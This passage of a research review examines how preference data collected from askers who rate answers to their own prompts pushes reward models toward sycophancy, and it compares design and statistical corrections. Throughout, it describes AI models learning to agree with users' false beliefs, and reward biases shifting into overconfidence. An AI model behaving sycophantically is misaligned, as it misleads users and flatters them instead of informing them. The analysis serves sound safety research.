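The person who complained about the pasta recipe can't easily tell whether the complaint applies to everyone. A developer can get a second opinion by showing the same answer to raters who didn't write the prompt. How much this helps depends on how the developer chooses those raters and what the raters know about the asker.

### Random assignment

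The simplest change is to give each prompt to a rater picked at random. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's diagram of the problem, this removes the arrow from the person to the prompt but keeps the arrow from the person to the choice, because raters still have their own preferences. Cardiologists, for example, still prefer answers with jargon. The prompt also still states the asker's view.

When a stranger rates the answers, the ratings no longer draw on the asker's knowledge of what the question was for. The reward model also loses the chance to learn from the prompt what sort of person is asking, which may have helped the pooled model in PRISM-X. Developers can limit both losses by sending only some prompts to strangers. In the simulation with Anthropic's data, accuracy on mismatched cases recovered as the training set included more of them, so sending even one prompt in ten to a stranger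 might be worthwhile.

Random assignment satisfies positivity within the pool, but a prompt can still have no raters from a particular group. If a group makes up 5% of the pool and ten random people rate each prompt, about 60% of prompts will have no rater from that group (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

Some developers collect ratings on prompts that no real user asked. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later release from the same project, describes the prompts as synthetic messages from a hypothetical user. Because raters did not ask the questions themselves, their beliefs could not influence which prompts they saw. But these data can't show how useful an asker's knowledge is, because nobody had wanted an answer to the questions.

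### Several raters for the same answers

In Anthropic's 2022 data and in PRISM, one person rates the answers to each prompt, so a surprising choice could be due to the person, the prompt or the answers. In a crossed design, several people rate the same answers to the same prompts, so differences between their choices must come from the people, including their moods and mistakes.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset is a large public example. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports 233,319 comparisons from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, two thirds of them not in English. At least 25,820 comparisons, or 11% of the total, come from the 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each.

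For the crossed portion, Meta had a Llama model, rather than participants, write 1,146 opening prompts in English, which professional translators put into the other languages. Participants rated answers to these prompts before moving on to prompts of their own. They also wrote the follow-up messages, so from the second turn they were rating answers to their own messages even in conversations with a preset opening.

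The two portions also cover different subjects. Meta told the model that wrote the shared prompts to avoid politics, misinformation, and physical and mental health, among other topics, but invited participants to write their own prompts about things that mattered to them, including politics and religion. The dataset may therefore contain ten people's choices between answers about planning a trip, but only the asker's choice between answers about a disputed election. As a result, it can't provide a good test of whether askers reward agreement with false beliefs more than other people do. Researchers could cheaply fill part of the gap by showing a few strangers the participants' own opening prompts and the answers Meta has already collected.

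A crossed design covers fewer prompts, since ten ratings of one prompt use the same budget as rating ten prompts once each. Even with ten ratings of a prompt, the share of raters who prefer an answer has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so the data are more useful for finding patterns across many prompts than for studying a single one.

### Answers that differ enough to choose between

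Raters can reject an agreeing answer only if they see a different one, and language models often give similar answers to the same prompt. When GPT-4o wrote four separate answers to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four began "Of course!" Meta's remedy is *negatively correlated sampling*, in which one model writes several answers at once and is told to represent diverse values. With this method, GPT-4o's answers included one suggesting that the user try the task for five minutes first.

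For Community Alignment, Llama wrote three answers to each opening prompt in this way and a fourth by default sampling. In a separate test on everyday prompts, Meta checked how often a set of four answers included at least one that reflected traditional values. The average share of such sets across models rose from 15% with ordinary sampling to 60% with the new method.

More varied answers also made preferences easier to learn. In *Cultivating Pluralism*, models fine-tuned on ordinary answers to PRISM prompts beat the original models on a chosen value only slightly more than half the time, while models fine-tuned on varied answers did so about 70–90% of the time. A GPT-4o judge both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from the data, but not what people prefer.

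Diverse values don't guarantee that one answer agrees with a false belief and another corrects it. To get such a pair for the parent's question about sugar, a developer would have to request one answer of each kind and match them for length and tone. Raters would then judge some answers that the assistant might rarely give.

### Representative samples and quotas

A representative sample makes the pool of raters resemble the population, but it doesn't remove confounding if those raters write their own prompts. In the two-group formula, the sample determines P(*A*), group *A*'s share of the population, but people's interests still determine P(*A* | *x*), the group's share of those who ask the question. PRISM's UK and US samples were representative, yet every participant rated answers to their own prompts. Representative samples help more with the separate problem that a panel drawn from one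 group may choose badly for everyone else, as some of PRISM's panels did.

A quota by topic and group sets each group's share of the ratings directly. For example, opponents of a tax reform might write 80% of the questions about it but supply only half of the ratings. The developer has to decide explicitly what the right shares are, which is the same choice as the one between 0.78 and 0.60 in the theory section.

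Recruiting raters who meet demographic targets is harder than setting the targets. Anthropic's 2022 raters were a convenience sample, and Chalkidis notes that all of them lived in the United States, 68% were White and more than 70% had a degree. Meta gave its data vendor targets for age, gender, education and ethnicity, but it missed many of them. Men made up 69% of the Indian participants. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. All participants had to know some English, which may have excluded people with less education.

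After a second round of recruitment, Meta selected a subset of participants in each country that was balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but it could not also balance education. The subsets contain 2,215 of the 3,603 participants, so a researcher who wants balance has to exclude about 39% of them.

The demographically balanced subset of American participants was not politically balanced. In that subset, 33.7% called themselves left-leaning and 14.5% right-leaning, a slightly wider gap than among all American participants (32.8% and 16.8%).

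For sycophancy, the most relevant quota is on what raters believe about the subject of the prompt. If one outsider in five thinks that sugar makes children hyperactive, a panel of five random outsiders will include no believers about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A developer could survey raters about many common misconceptions well in advance, then reserve two of the five places for believers. Asking just before the rating would draw attention to the belief, and if the developer asked afterwards, the answer being rated might already have changed the belief, as happened in the flattery experiments.

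### Telling outsiders what the asker wanted

Outside raters lack context, such as the parent's plans for a birthday party. This probably helps explain why the 2013 search study needed more ratings from outsiders than from askers. One solution is to have the asker write a sentence or two about what the question is for and show this note to the outside raters.

In *CommunityBench* (2026), three annotators compared answers under instructions to avoid personal bias and judge only by a written profile of a community. Such a profile describes what a group is like, whereas the parent's note would describe one person's purpose. Meta gave the raters in Community Alignment nearly the opposite instruction, to rely only on their own opinions. Both instructions can bias the ratings, since judging on someone else's behalf encourages deference and relying on one's own opinions encourages raters to favor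 answers they agree with.

The wording of the note matters for the same reason. "I'm planning a party for tomorrow" helps an outsider judge whether the answer is useful, but "I need to convince my mother to stop giving him sweets" also reveals which answer would please the parent. Developers could have askers state only their purpose, and have outsiders judge separately whether the answer serves that purpose and whether it is accurate.

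Notes take the asker's time, and they have other drawbacks. Having to explain a question may lead people to write clearer prompts than they normally would. If outsiders read the note but the reward model's input doesn't include it, the note becomes hidden context, and the model has to average over the purposes a prompt could have. Developers can add the note to the input, but ordinary users won't supply one later. Notes also won't make outsiders' ratings fully match the asker's, since the outsiders in Wakeling and colleagues' search study had such descriptions and still often disagreed with the asker.

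A more serious objection is that outsiders may defer to the view in the prompt however well they understand the request. A developer can measure this by giving some raters the original prompt and others a version without the stated view, such as "Does sugar make children hyperactive?" Both groups would judge the same two answers, which would have to make sense as replies to either version. If the answer that agrees with the stated view wins more often with the original prompt, the difference estimates deference. This estimate needs a comparison with harmless rewordings, because these can change ratings too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale, and their scores for two wordings of the same request differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

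Outsiders don't always defer to the person asking. One prompt in Hitzig and colleagues' data comes from a fictional manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. The criteria that participants rated highly for this prompt include challenging the stereotype. But few people would want to defer to that manager, and outsiders may be gentler with a worried parent who is mistaken about sugar.

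### Prompts that people won't share

Many people would not want a stranger to read their questions about an illness or a marriage. Community Alignment told its participants to leave out anything that could identify them. Such rules protect participants' privacy, but they also remove some of the prompts where the asker knows the most and has the most at stake.

Developers could ask users for permission to share each prompt with outside raters, or change the identifying details first. However, people who agree to share may differ from those who refuse, and a changed detail may be the reason one answer suited the asker better. If a prompt cannot be shared at all, the asker is the only possible human rater. Comparing askers' and outsiders' ratings on shared prompts gives a rough idea of how far to trust askers' ratings on private ones, but it may underestimate the problem if people are most defensive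 about private matters.

### Asking for reasons

When people explain their choices, a developer can see whether the parent chose an answer for its party advice or because it blamed sugar. Participants gave written reasons for 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment. The person who asked still rates the answers, though, and may not know or admit that they liked being agreed with. Written reasons are most useful when a rater cites a false claim as a merit of the answer.

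Hitzig and colleagues asked for reasons in a more structured form. After ranking four answers, participants rated six suggested criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. For a question about universal basic income, the criteria included citing real trials and presenting both sides. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

The researchers then tested whether these criteria predicted other people's choices. 685 returning participants and 297 new ones ranked fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. Given two answers, both groups preferred the one that better met the criteria only a little over 60% of the time. The similar results for the two groups suggest that the criteria did not merely describe the tastes of the people who wrote them.

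Criteria that participants add bring back a form of author-coupling, because only the person who added a criterion rated it. One of the researchers' scoring methods partly allows for this by multiplying each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of its number of raters. A criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with a single rater and the same average. Showing added criteria to a few other participants would address the problem more directly, but would require more ratings.

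Reasons take time to write and check. Meta required them in English so that its vendor could audit them, and it removed more than 350 people who failed multiple checks. Hitzig and colleagues used language models to discard unusable criteria, such as "+1", and to merge others into a short list for each prompt. They warn that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants. A minority's reason for disliking an answer could therefore disappear, even if a representative sample had included it.

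### Recording who wrote and who rated

Adding a code for the asker and a code for the rater to each rating would show which ratings came from the person who asked. Anthropic's public data come from 115 people but don't show who made which choice. PRISM and Community Alignment link each choice to a person, so researchers can study disagreement in those datasets.

The codes let researchers measure the link, but don't weaken it by themselves. If the dataset also records relevant traits or beliefs, researchers can reweight the ratings later. The codes also show when 5,000 ratings come from only 50 people. Recording the instructions and the time of each rating helps too, since both can affect the rater's choice. The main drawback is the risk to privacy, because a series of prompts linked to one code can reveal who wrote them even without a name.

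### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose researchers collect 1,000 sincere prompts that contain a false belief, each from a different person. For each prompt, the asker and five random outsiders choose between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If about half of each group chooses the agreeing answer and all ratings are independent, the difference between the askers' and outsiders' rates has a standard error of

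$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{1000} + \frac{0.25}{5000}} \approx 0.017$$

or about 1.7 percentage points. An observed gap of 1.96 times that, about 3.4 points, is significant at the usual 5% threshold. To have an 80% chance of getting a significant result, the true gap would need to be about 4.9 points.

Ratings of the same prompt aren't independent, because all six people see the same two answers. If the agreeing answer happens to be better written, they will all tend to choose it. Let *c*ₒ be the correlation between two outsiders' ratings of the same prompt, and *c*ₐ the correlation between the asker's rating and an outsider's. The standard error becomes

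$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{1000}\left(1 + \frac{1 + 4c_o}{5} - 2c_a\right)}$$

| Correlation between outsiders | Correlation between asker and outsider | Standard error | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.7 points | 3.4 points |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.7 points | 3.4 points |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.9 points | 3.7 points |

Correlation between raters helps when the asker shares it, because anything that makes a prompt's agreeing answer attractive to everyone cancels out when the asker's ratings are compared with the outsiders'. But it hurts when outsiders agree with one another for reasons the asker doesn't share, which could easily happen if they all misread the prompt in the same way.

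Adding outsiders helps little after the first few. If ratings are independent, raising the number of outsiders to 20 per prompt increases the total from 6,000 ratings to 21,000 but lowers the smallest significant gap only from 3.4 points to 3.2. Using 3,000 prompts with one outsider each would lower it to 2.5 points with only 6,000 ratings. That design requires three times as many sincere but mistaken askers, who may be harder to find than raters.

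The extra outsiders are useful for comparing askers with outsiders who share their belief. If a fifth of the outsiders share it, they supply about 1,000 of the 5,000 ratings, and a gap of about 4.4 points between the two groups is then significant.

These figures assume that 5,000 different outsiders each rate one prompt, but a real study would probably use fewer people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use a standard correction for grouped ratings, the *design effect*:

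$$1 + (n - 1)\rho$$

Here *n* is the number of ratings in each group and ρ is the correlation between ratings in the same group. If 100 outsiders rate 50 prompts each, and ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45. The 5,000 ratings then contain about as much information as 1,450 independent ones. If there is no correlation within prompts, the smallest significant gap rises from 3.4 to 4.0 points. Calculating this correction requires rater codes.

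### Biases that separate raters share

More raters help average out individual quirks, but not a bias that most of them share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that working conditions could cause such a bias, because raters at the same company may have the same workload and see the same distressing material. They hypothesize that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They have no data on preference raters, and the reports of strain they cite come mostly from content moderation and safety labelling.

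Their arithmetic shows how such a bias could survive in a large dataset. Suppose 20% of ratings come from raters under strain, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a validating answer. The overall rate of choosing that answer then rises by 3 percentage points, however many raters there are. If raters would otherwise split evenly, a reward model would score the validating answer about 0.12 higher. After tuning at β = 3, a model that started with no preference would give that answer about 59% of the time.

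The strain of working with distressing material may lead raters to choose validating answers more often, and a comparison of askers and outsiders could miss this bias. If researchers hired both groups through the same company, the bias could raise both groups' rates of choosing validating answers equally and cancel out in the difference. If only the outsiders worked under strain, askers would look less biased by comparison. Researchers could test whether raters choose validating answers more often the longer they have been exposed to distressing material, but companies would need to link ratings to individual work histories.

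Companies usually control quality by removing careless raters. In the training phase of Community Alignment, some tasks had one relevant answer among irrelevant ones, such as a recipe and a joke. Meta removed people who failed such a test twice. In an example from *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting how people labelled a dataset, researchers asked raters how offensive tweets were. Each batch of 40 questions included one attention check, two repeated questions and two tweets with obvious answers. The researchers dropped every batch with at least two failures, which removed 12% of the data.

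Removing inconsistent raters can change the majority verdict as well as the amount of noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examined ratings of how harmful various prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. It measured each person's inconsistency on a theme, such as privacy, by comparing how much their ratings varied within the theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. People with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the rest. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

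In simulated panels of five, drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, but drawing only from the less consistent half also changed it on 11, so the changes don't show that filtering made the verdicts better. The consistency measure can also penalise careful distinctions, since someone who considers one privacy question harmless and another dangerous will look inconsistent. The study leaves open whether such filtering improves reward models. Traits such as age, education and politics explained almost none of the inconsistency, so companies can't avoid it by recruiting different kinds of people.

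Repeated items test consistency more directly. The study recommends that 5–8% of each person's items be repeats, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. It estimates the added cost at 5–10%, compared with 15–25% for a scheme that also tests reworded items and at least 50% for a full research study. Judging one person's consistency takes at least 15–20 repeats, or about 190 to 400 ratings at those rates, but in the design with 100 outsiders, each gives only 50 ratings. Researchers can't use this method to screen an asker who contributes a single prompt, although they could ask that person to judge the same answers again a few days later.

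Screening by agreement with other raters would be worse for askers, because it would penalize them whenever knowing the question's purpose led them to choose differently. Screening by consistency can let mistaken askers through. A parent who is certain that sugar makes children hyperactive will probably choose the same answer every time, and so will pass.

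## Statistical and training corrections after collection

A developer who already has ratings from askers can't change how they were collected, so how much the developer can still correct depends mostly on what information the dataset includes about the raters.

### Reweighting the askers

If the dataset records each rater's group, the developer can weight every rating by the group's share of the population divided by its share among the people who asked that prompt:

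$$w_g = \frac{P(g)}{P(g \mid x)}$$

In the theory section's example, two groups are equally large, but group A writes 80% of the prompts. A's ratings get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and B's get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted share preferring answer 1 is then 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.60, the same as in the population. If the developer multiplies each choice's penalty by its weight while fitting the reward model, answer 1's lead falls from 1.27 points to 0.41.

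The price is noise, because a few people now carry much of the result. Statisticians express this as the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of equally weighted ratings that would be as precise:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

The table keeps the two groups' preferences fixed and changes only who asks. The last column is the 95% margin of error on the reweighted average for 1,000 ratings.

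| Askers from A and B | Weights for A and B | Average without weights | Average with weights | Effective sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.625 and 2.5 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 64% | 3 points |
| 95% and 5% | 0.53 and 10 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 19% | 6 points |
| 98% and 2% | 0.51 and 25 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 8% | 10 points |
| 100% and 0% | 0.5 and undefined | 0.90 | – | – | – |

In the third row, 20 people from group B determine half of the estimate. The fourth row has nobody from group B to weight, so positivity fails. Group B's preference could be anything from 0 to 1, so the population average could be anything from 0.45 to 0.95, and more data from group A would not narrow that range. A method that returns a single number in this case relies on an assumption about group B's preference, perhaps that B judges these answers the same way it judges answers to other prompts.

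Developers can limit the noise by capping the weights, but this brings some of the bias back. With a 98/2 split, a cap of 5 raises the effective sample size from 8% to 48% of the actual sample size, but it also moves the weighted average from 0.60 to 0.80.

Real prompts are also nearly all unique, so the developer has to estimate P(*g* | *x*) with a classifier that guesses the asker's group from the prompt. The more clearly a prompt reveals that group, the more extreme the weights become. The method also assumes that the members of group B who asked are typical of the group. A lay person who asks which blood thinner suits a certain arrhythmia has probably read more about it than most lay people, and weighting by group cannot correct for that.

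Unlike sending prompts to strangers, reweighting keeps every rating in the hands of someone who knew what the question was for. It also lets the developer choose which mix of askers to target. If group A will make up only 30% of future askers, weights of 0.375 and 3.5 give the 0.48 that those askers would produce, but reduce the effective sample to 39% of its original size.

The parent's question about sugar is a harder case. In the earlier invented numbers, believers are 95% of askers and 20% of outsiders. Weighting believing askers by about 0.21 and sceptical askers by 16 would recover the outsiders' rate of 0.40, but it would reduce the effective sample size by 92%. Few datasets record whether a rater believes that sugar causes hyperactivity, and sceptics who ask why it does are not typical of sceptics in general.

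### Using a few random ratings to correct many biased ones

Causal preference optimisation, an early method for language models that Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024, weights texts instead of people. It multiplies each rating of a single text by the probability that the language model being tuned would write that text, divided by the probability that the dataset showed it to a reader. The average of these weighted ratings estimates how well readers would rate the tuned model's own writing. The estimate is unbiased if the researchers assigned texts to readers at random with known probabilities, and if the tuned model never writes a text that the dataset could not have shown, which is the positivity condition applied to texts.

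Nobody knows the corresponding probabilities when people write their own prompts, but a second version of the method suggests a way to use such data. It adds a model *ĝ* that predicts the rating of any text:

$$\text{estimated value} = \underbrace{\text{average of } w\,(Y - \hat g(X))}_{\text{randomly assigned texts}} + \underbrace{\text{average of } \hat g(\tilde X)}_{\text{texts a model writes}}$$

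*Y* is a recorded rating, and *w* is the weight described above. The second average needs a similar weight if an older model wrote the texts. The estimate is right if either the weights or the predictions are right, so statisticians call it *doubly robust*. The developer can therefore train *ĝ* on confounded ratings, because the first term measures the error of *ĝ* on the random ratings and removes that error from the estimate.

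In the two-group example, a predictor trained on askers' choices would estimate that 78% prefer answer 1. If randomly assigned raters choose it 60% of the time, the first term is −0.18 and the total is 0.60. Good predictions reduce the noise in the estimate, so a developer with millions of askers' ratings may need relatively few from randomly assigned raters. This strengthens the case for sending a small share of prompts to strangers. However, the method treats strangers' ratings as the standard, so their misreadings carry over into the estimate.

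Without any random ratings, *ĝ* has to account for every confounder. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers rarely know them all, particularly for text.

Later methods with similar names address other errors. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a tuning algorithm that stays accurate with enough data if either the preference model or the starting language model is correctly specified. This protects against using a wrong formula, such as Bradley-Terry where it doesn't fit, but a preference model that correctly describes the askers would still give 0.78.

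*CausalRM* accounts for users choosing which replies to rate. It weights each piece of feedback using the probability that a user would give feedback on that reply, and separately corrects for mistaken clicks. In the earlier example with hearts, where users click twice as often on farewells they like, a heart on a farewell should count half as much. Those click rates are hard to estimate from a log of hearts. The reported improvements on two safety benchmarks were 49.2% and 32.7%.

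### Adding the rater to the model's input

Instead of weighting the ratings, a developer can add the rater's group to the reward model's input, so that the model learns a separate lead for each group (2.20 points in A and −0.85 in B). The developer can then combine the groups in any proportion or serve each user according to their own group, much as PRISM-X's personalised model used a code for each person. This model still needs positivity, as the multihead models in the simulation did. If group B never rated answers about blood thinners, the model can only extrapolate B's lead on that topic from other topics.

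Many datasets don't record the trait. *MixDPO* (2026) treats Anthropic's 2022 data as a comparatively homogeneous control case, partly because the release doesn't say who made each choice. That reasonably describes what researchers can observe in the data, but the crowdworkers may still have disagreed as much as anyone else.

Without such records, a 60% majority for answer 1 looks the same whether everyone prefers it with probability 0.6 or the two groups prefer it with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved an impossibility result for pooled comparisons, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to any continuous model of how people choose.

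They also show that knowing only that two choices came from the same person is enough to detect hidden disagreement. Suppose each rater judged the same pair twice, independently. If everyone chose answer 1 with probability 0.6, they would choose it both times in 0.6² = 36% of cases. With the two groups, the figure is (0.9² + 0.3²)/2 = 45%. The difference, 0.09, is the variance in choice probabilities between people.

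People seldom rate the same pair twice, so Shirali and colleagues estimate that figure with a model trained on pairs of different comparisons by the same person. They then add the resulting variance to the formula that links scores to choices. In the two-group example with random assignment, this correction moves answer 1's lead from 0.41 to about 0.70, close to the true average of 0.67. The correction is approximate and doesn't change the groups' weights, so if group A supplies 80% of the ratings, the result leans towards that group's preferences.

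An exact method needs a rater from every group for every comparison, and it keeps only the comparisons on which they all agree. In the example, one rater from each group would agree on answer 1 in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of cases and on answer 2 in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. Half the log of 27/7 is 0.67, which equals the average lead. But the method discards the other 66% of cases, and Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any exact method that tunes the language model directly on the choices must also discard the comparisons on which raters disagree. They suggest fitting a reward model for each group and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but again requires knowing the groups.

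*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered the separate preferences of two simulated annotators without any record of who made which choice, a result that seems to contradict the impossibility proof. It did so by assuming the correct number of annotators and the correct rule for how they chose. A developer with real ratings would have to guess both.

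Corrections require less guesswork when ratings are more detailed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, describes work showing that choices between two answers may not be enough to separate hidden groups, and that feedback on three answers can help. PRISM already has such data, with up to four scored answers to each opening prompt. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether a split vote reflects lasting differences between people or indifference hidden by a forced choice. A 60/40 split, for example, could come from people who found the two answers equally good but had to choose one. Allowing ties would help distinguish these cases.

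### A penalty on agreement

A developer mainly worried about sycophancy might change the reward rather than the ratings. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest change that keeps tuning from making a model agree with false beliefs more often than it did before.

By the covariance theorem, tuning raises agreement exactly when the average of *e* to the power β*r* is larger among the agreeing answers (*m*₁) than among the correcting ones (*m*₀). Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies *m*₁ by *e* to the power −βλ, so the developer needs a λ that brings *m*₁ down to *m*₀:

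$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}$$

If *m*₁ is already the smaller, the penalty is zero. Otherwise the penalty keeps agreement at its starting rate. All agreeing answers to a prompt get the same penalty, so the reward model's ranking within the agreeing answers, and within the correcting answers, does not change. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that meet the condition, this one is closest to the model that ordinary tuning would have produced.

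In the example with one false belief and two sets of raters, the askers' reward gap was 1.24 and every answer of the same kind had the same score, so the penalty is also 1.24. With this penalty, agreement stays at 30% instead of rising to 60%. In the example with crude flattery, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.30, because tuning at β = 1 raised agreement even though the reward gap was slightly negative (−0.09). A developer who looked only at average scores would have applied no penalty.

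Calculating a penalty for every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. It holds the average rate of agreement steady, though agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

Both versions need a reliable way to detect which answers agree, including those that agree only by omission, and some way to tell which prompts contain a false belief. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the agreeing answers in the 1.24 example. At β = 1, agreement rises from 30% to 39% of all answers, and undetected agreement rises from 6% to 18%. At β = 3, agreement reaches about 80%, nearly all of it undetected.

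Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers. They leave open whether the minimal penalty preserves more of tuning's benefits than cruder penalties do. The minimal penalty also does not correct the agreement a model showed before tuning.

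### Editing a trained reward model

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias from inside the reward model. They recorded the model's internal activations for answers that accepted the user's suggestion and for answers that didn't, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Before the model scored an answer, they removed the component along that direction from the answer's activations. They tried this on five reward models with four sets of questions.

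The reward models agreed with wrong suggestions less often in 17 of the 20 cases. But in 18 of the 20, they agreed less often with correct suggestions on questions they got wrong by themselves. Averaged over all the cases, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 44% to 38%, while agreement with correct ones fell from 51% to 27%. One model did worse on both measures on school mathematics problems, where its agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89% and its agreement with correct ones fell from 96% to 28%.

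The same technique worked well for length and expressions of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues conclude that reward models represent user agreement in much the same direction as useful information. That makes sense if askers are often right. A patient who reports a drug's unusual side effect is giving evidence, and a reward model that can't use that evidence will score some correct answers too low.

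Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tuned a small Llama model with a penalty on long answers. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model stated more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same tuning without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Sycophancy did not change significantly, but it is related to answer length. In 14,375 answers to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be at fault, those that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. A developer who penalised length to make a model like PRISM-X's less wordy could therefore favour endorsement by accident.

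Lamparth and colleagues prove that a tester can't tell from scores on a fixed set of answers whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. To find out, the developer has to use the corrected reward to select answers or train a model, and then check the resulting answers for other problems. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported results to rule out such a shift. When the people who asked the questions also rated the answers, a suitable test of a correction would count how often the tuned model agrees with mistaken users and with correct ones, and measure the length and confidence of its answers.

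In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested their correction by tuning with it. Their method changes only the last layer of a reward model, which turns the model's internal representation into a score. They prepare separate edits for traits such as length, confidence and sycophancy, then apply the ones that most affect the scores on a new dataset. Choosing several edits for each dataset improved accuracy on three tests of bias by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on average, more than a fixed sycophancy edit did.

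They then tuned two small language models with the original and the edited version of one reward model. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results.

| Language model | Measure | Before tuning | Original reward | Edited reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophancy | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-4B | Quality (1–10) | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Sycophancy | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Quality (1–10) | 3.85 | 4.02 | 4.01 |

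This is better evidence than a benchmark score, because sycophancy fell below its starting level and judged quality did not drop. But sycophancy was low throughout, and a single sycophancy score doesn't measure whether the models still accepted correct suggestions. The method also selects edits without information about which answers people preferred, so it can't determine whether a trait should affect the scores.

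Another option is to retrain the reward model on altered examples. *RewardExplainer* (2026) rewrites the rejected answer in a pair to add an irrelevant feature that the reward model scores highly, then trains the model to still score the result below the preferred answer. For flattery, the rewrite might open by praising the parent's question. This works for features unrelated to an answer's merit, but not for agreement with the parent's claim, because changing whether an answer agrees also changes what it asserts.

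### Rubrics whose signs the developer fixes

A reward model that produces only one number gives a developer little to inspect. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from separate criteria. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a long statement of how the assistant should behave, into 329 criteria, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores each answer on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores.

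The sycophancy criterion partly meets the need for a good detector. The grader compares the answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and scores whether the substance changes. An assistant that tells a patient about a side effect with or without the patient's opinion in the prompt is not being sycophantic, although a simple agreement detector would penalise it for agreeing with the patient.

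To test the reward, Gaebler and colleagues had three models rate poems, mathematical solutions and arguments after the user said they liked or disliked the work. A stronger penalty on the sycophancy criterion substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models, including for arguments, which were not used in training. Some difference remained, partly because the grader made mistakes.

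Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version in which good behaviours could not get a negative weight and bad behaviours could not get a positive one, so the ratings determined how much each criterion mattered but could not reverse its direction. Results were similar. A developer could fit such a reward to askers' choices, which would let the parent's rating count in favour of useful party advice but never in favour of sycophancy. Gaebler and colleagues fitted their weights to rankings by language models, so their study doesn't show how well this would work with askers.

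In a related experiment with gender stereotypes added to the training choices, ordinary reward models passed most of the bias on to the tuned models, while the rubric-based ones passed on much less. The rubric had a criterion for treating people differently by gender but none for favouring a particular gender, so the reward could hardly express the stereotype. Self-agreement might enter the reward more easily, because a rubric also has criteria about harsh feedback, and askers who dislike correction could push up the weight on gentleness. The experiments trained models on answers selected from a fixed set, which is less likely to exploit such weaknesses than full reinforcement learning.

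### Written principles and AI judges

Shapira and colleagues favour replacing human raters with AI judges that follow written principles. This would remove confounding in the narrow sense. If one judge rates the answers to every prompt, its traits can't vary with who asked. Positivity would no longer be a problem either, because the judge could rate answers to any prompt.

However, the resulting figure would be the judge's own preference, not the askers' 0.78 or the population's 0.60. A developer might defend using that preference for questions of fact but would find it harder to defend for questions of taste. Unlike the asker, an AI judge also doesn't know what the question was for, which was true of the judge in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study. It can still defer to the view in the prompt, as the judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* often seemed to.

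Written principles don't reliably stop a model judge from favoring sycophantic answers. In the rubric study, three models ranked answers under a constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy. Sycophancy still had a positive coefficient in the weights that Gaebler and colleagues fitted to Gemma's rankings, so Gemma tended to rank the more sycophantic answer higher when the other criteria were equal. The coefficient was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Part of Gemma's result could reflect some good quality that sycophantic answers shared and the rubric missed. But because the three models differed, a developer has to test each judge, whatever its instructions.

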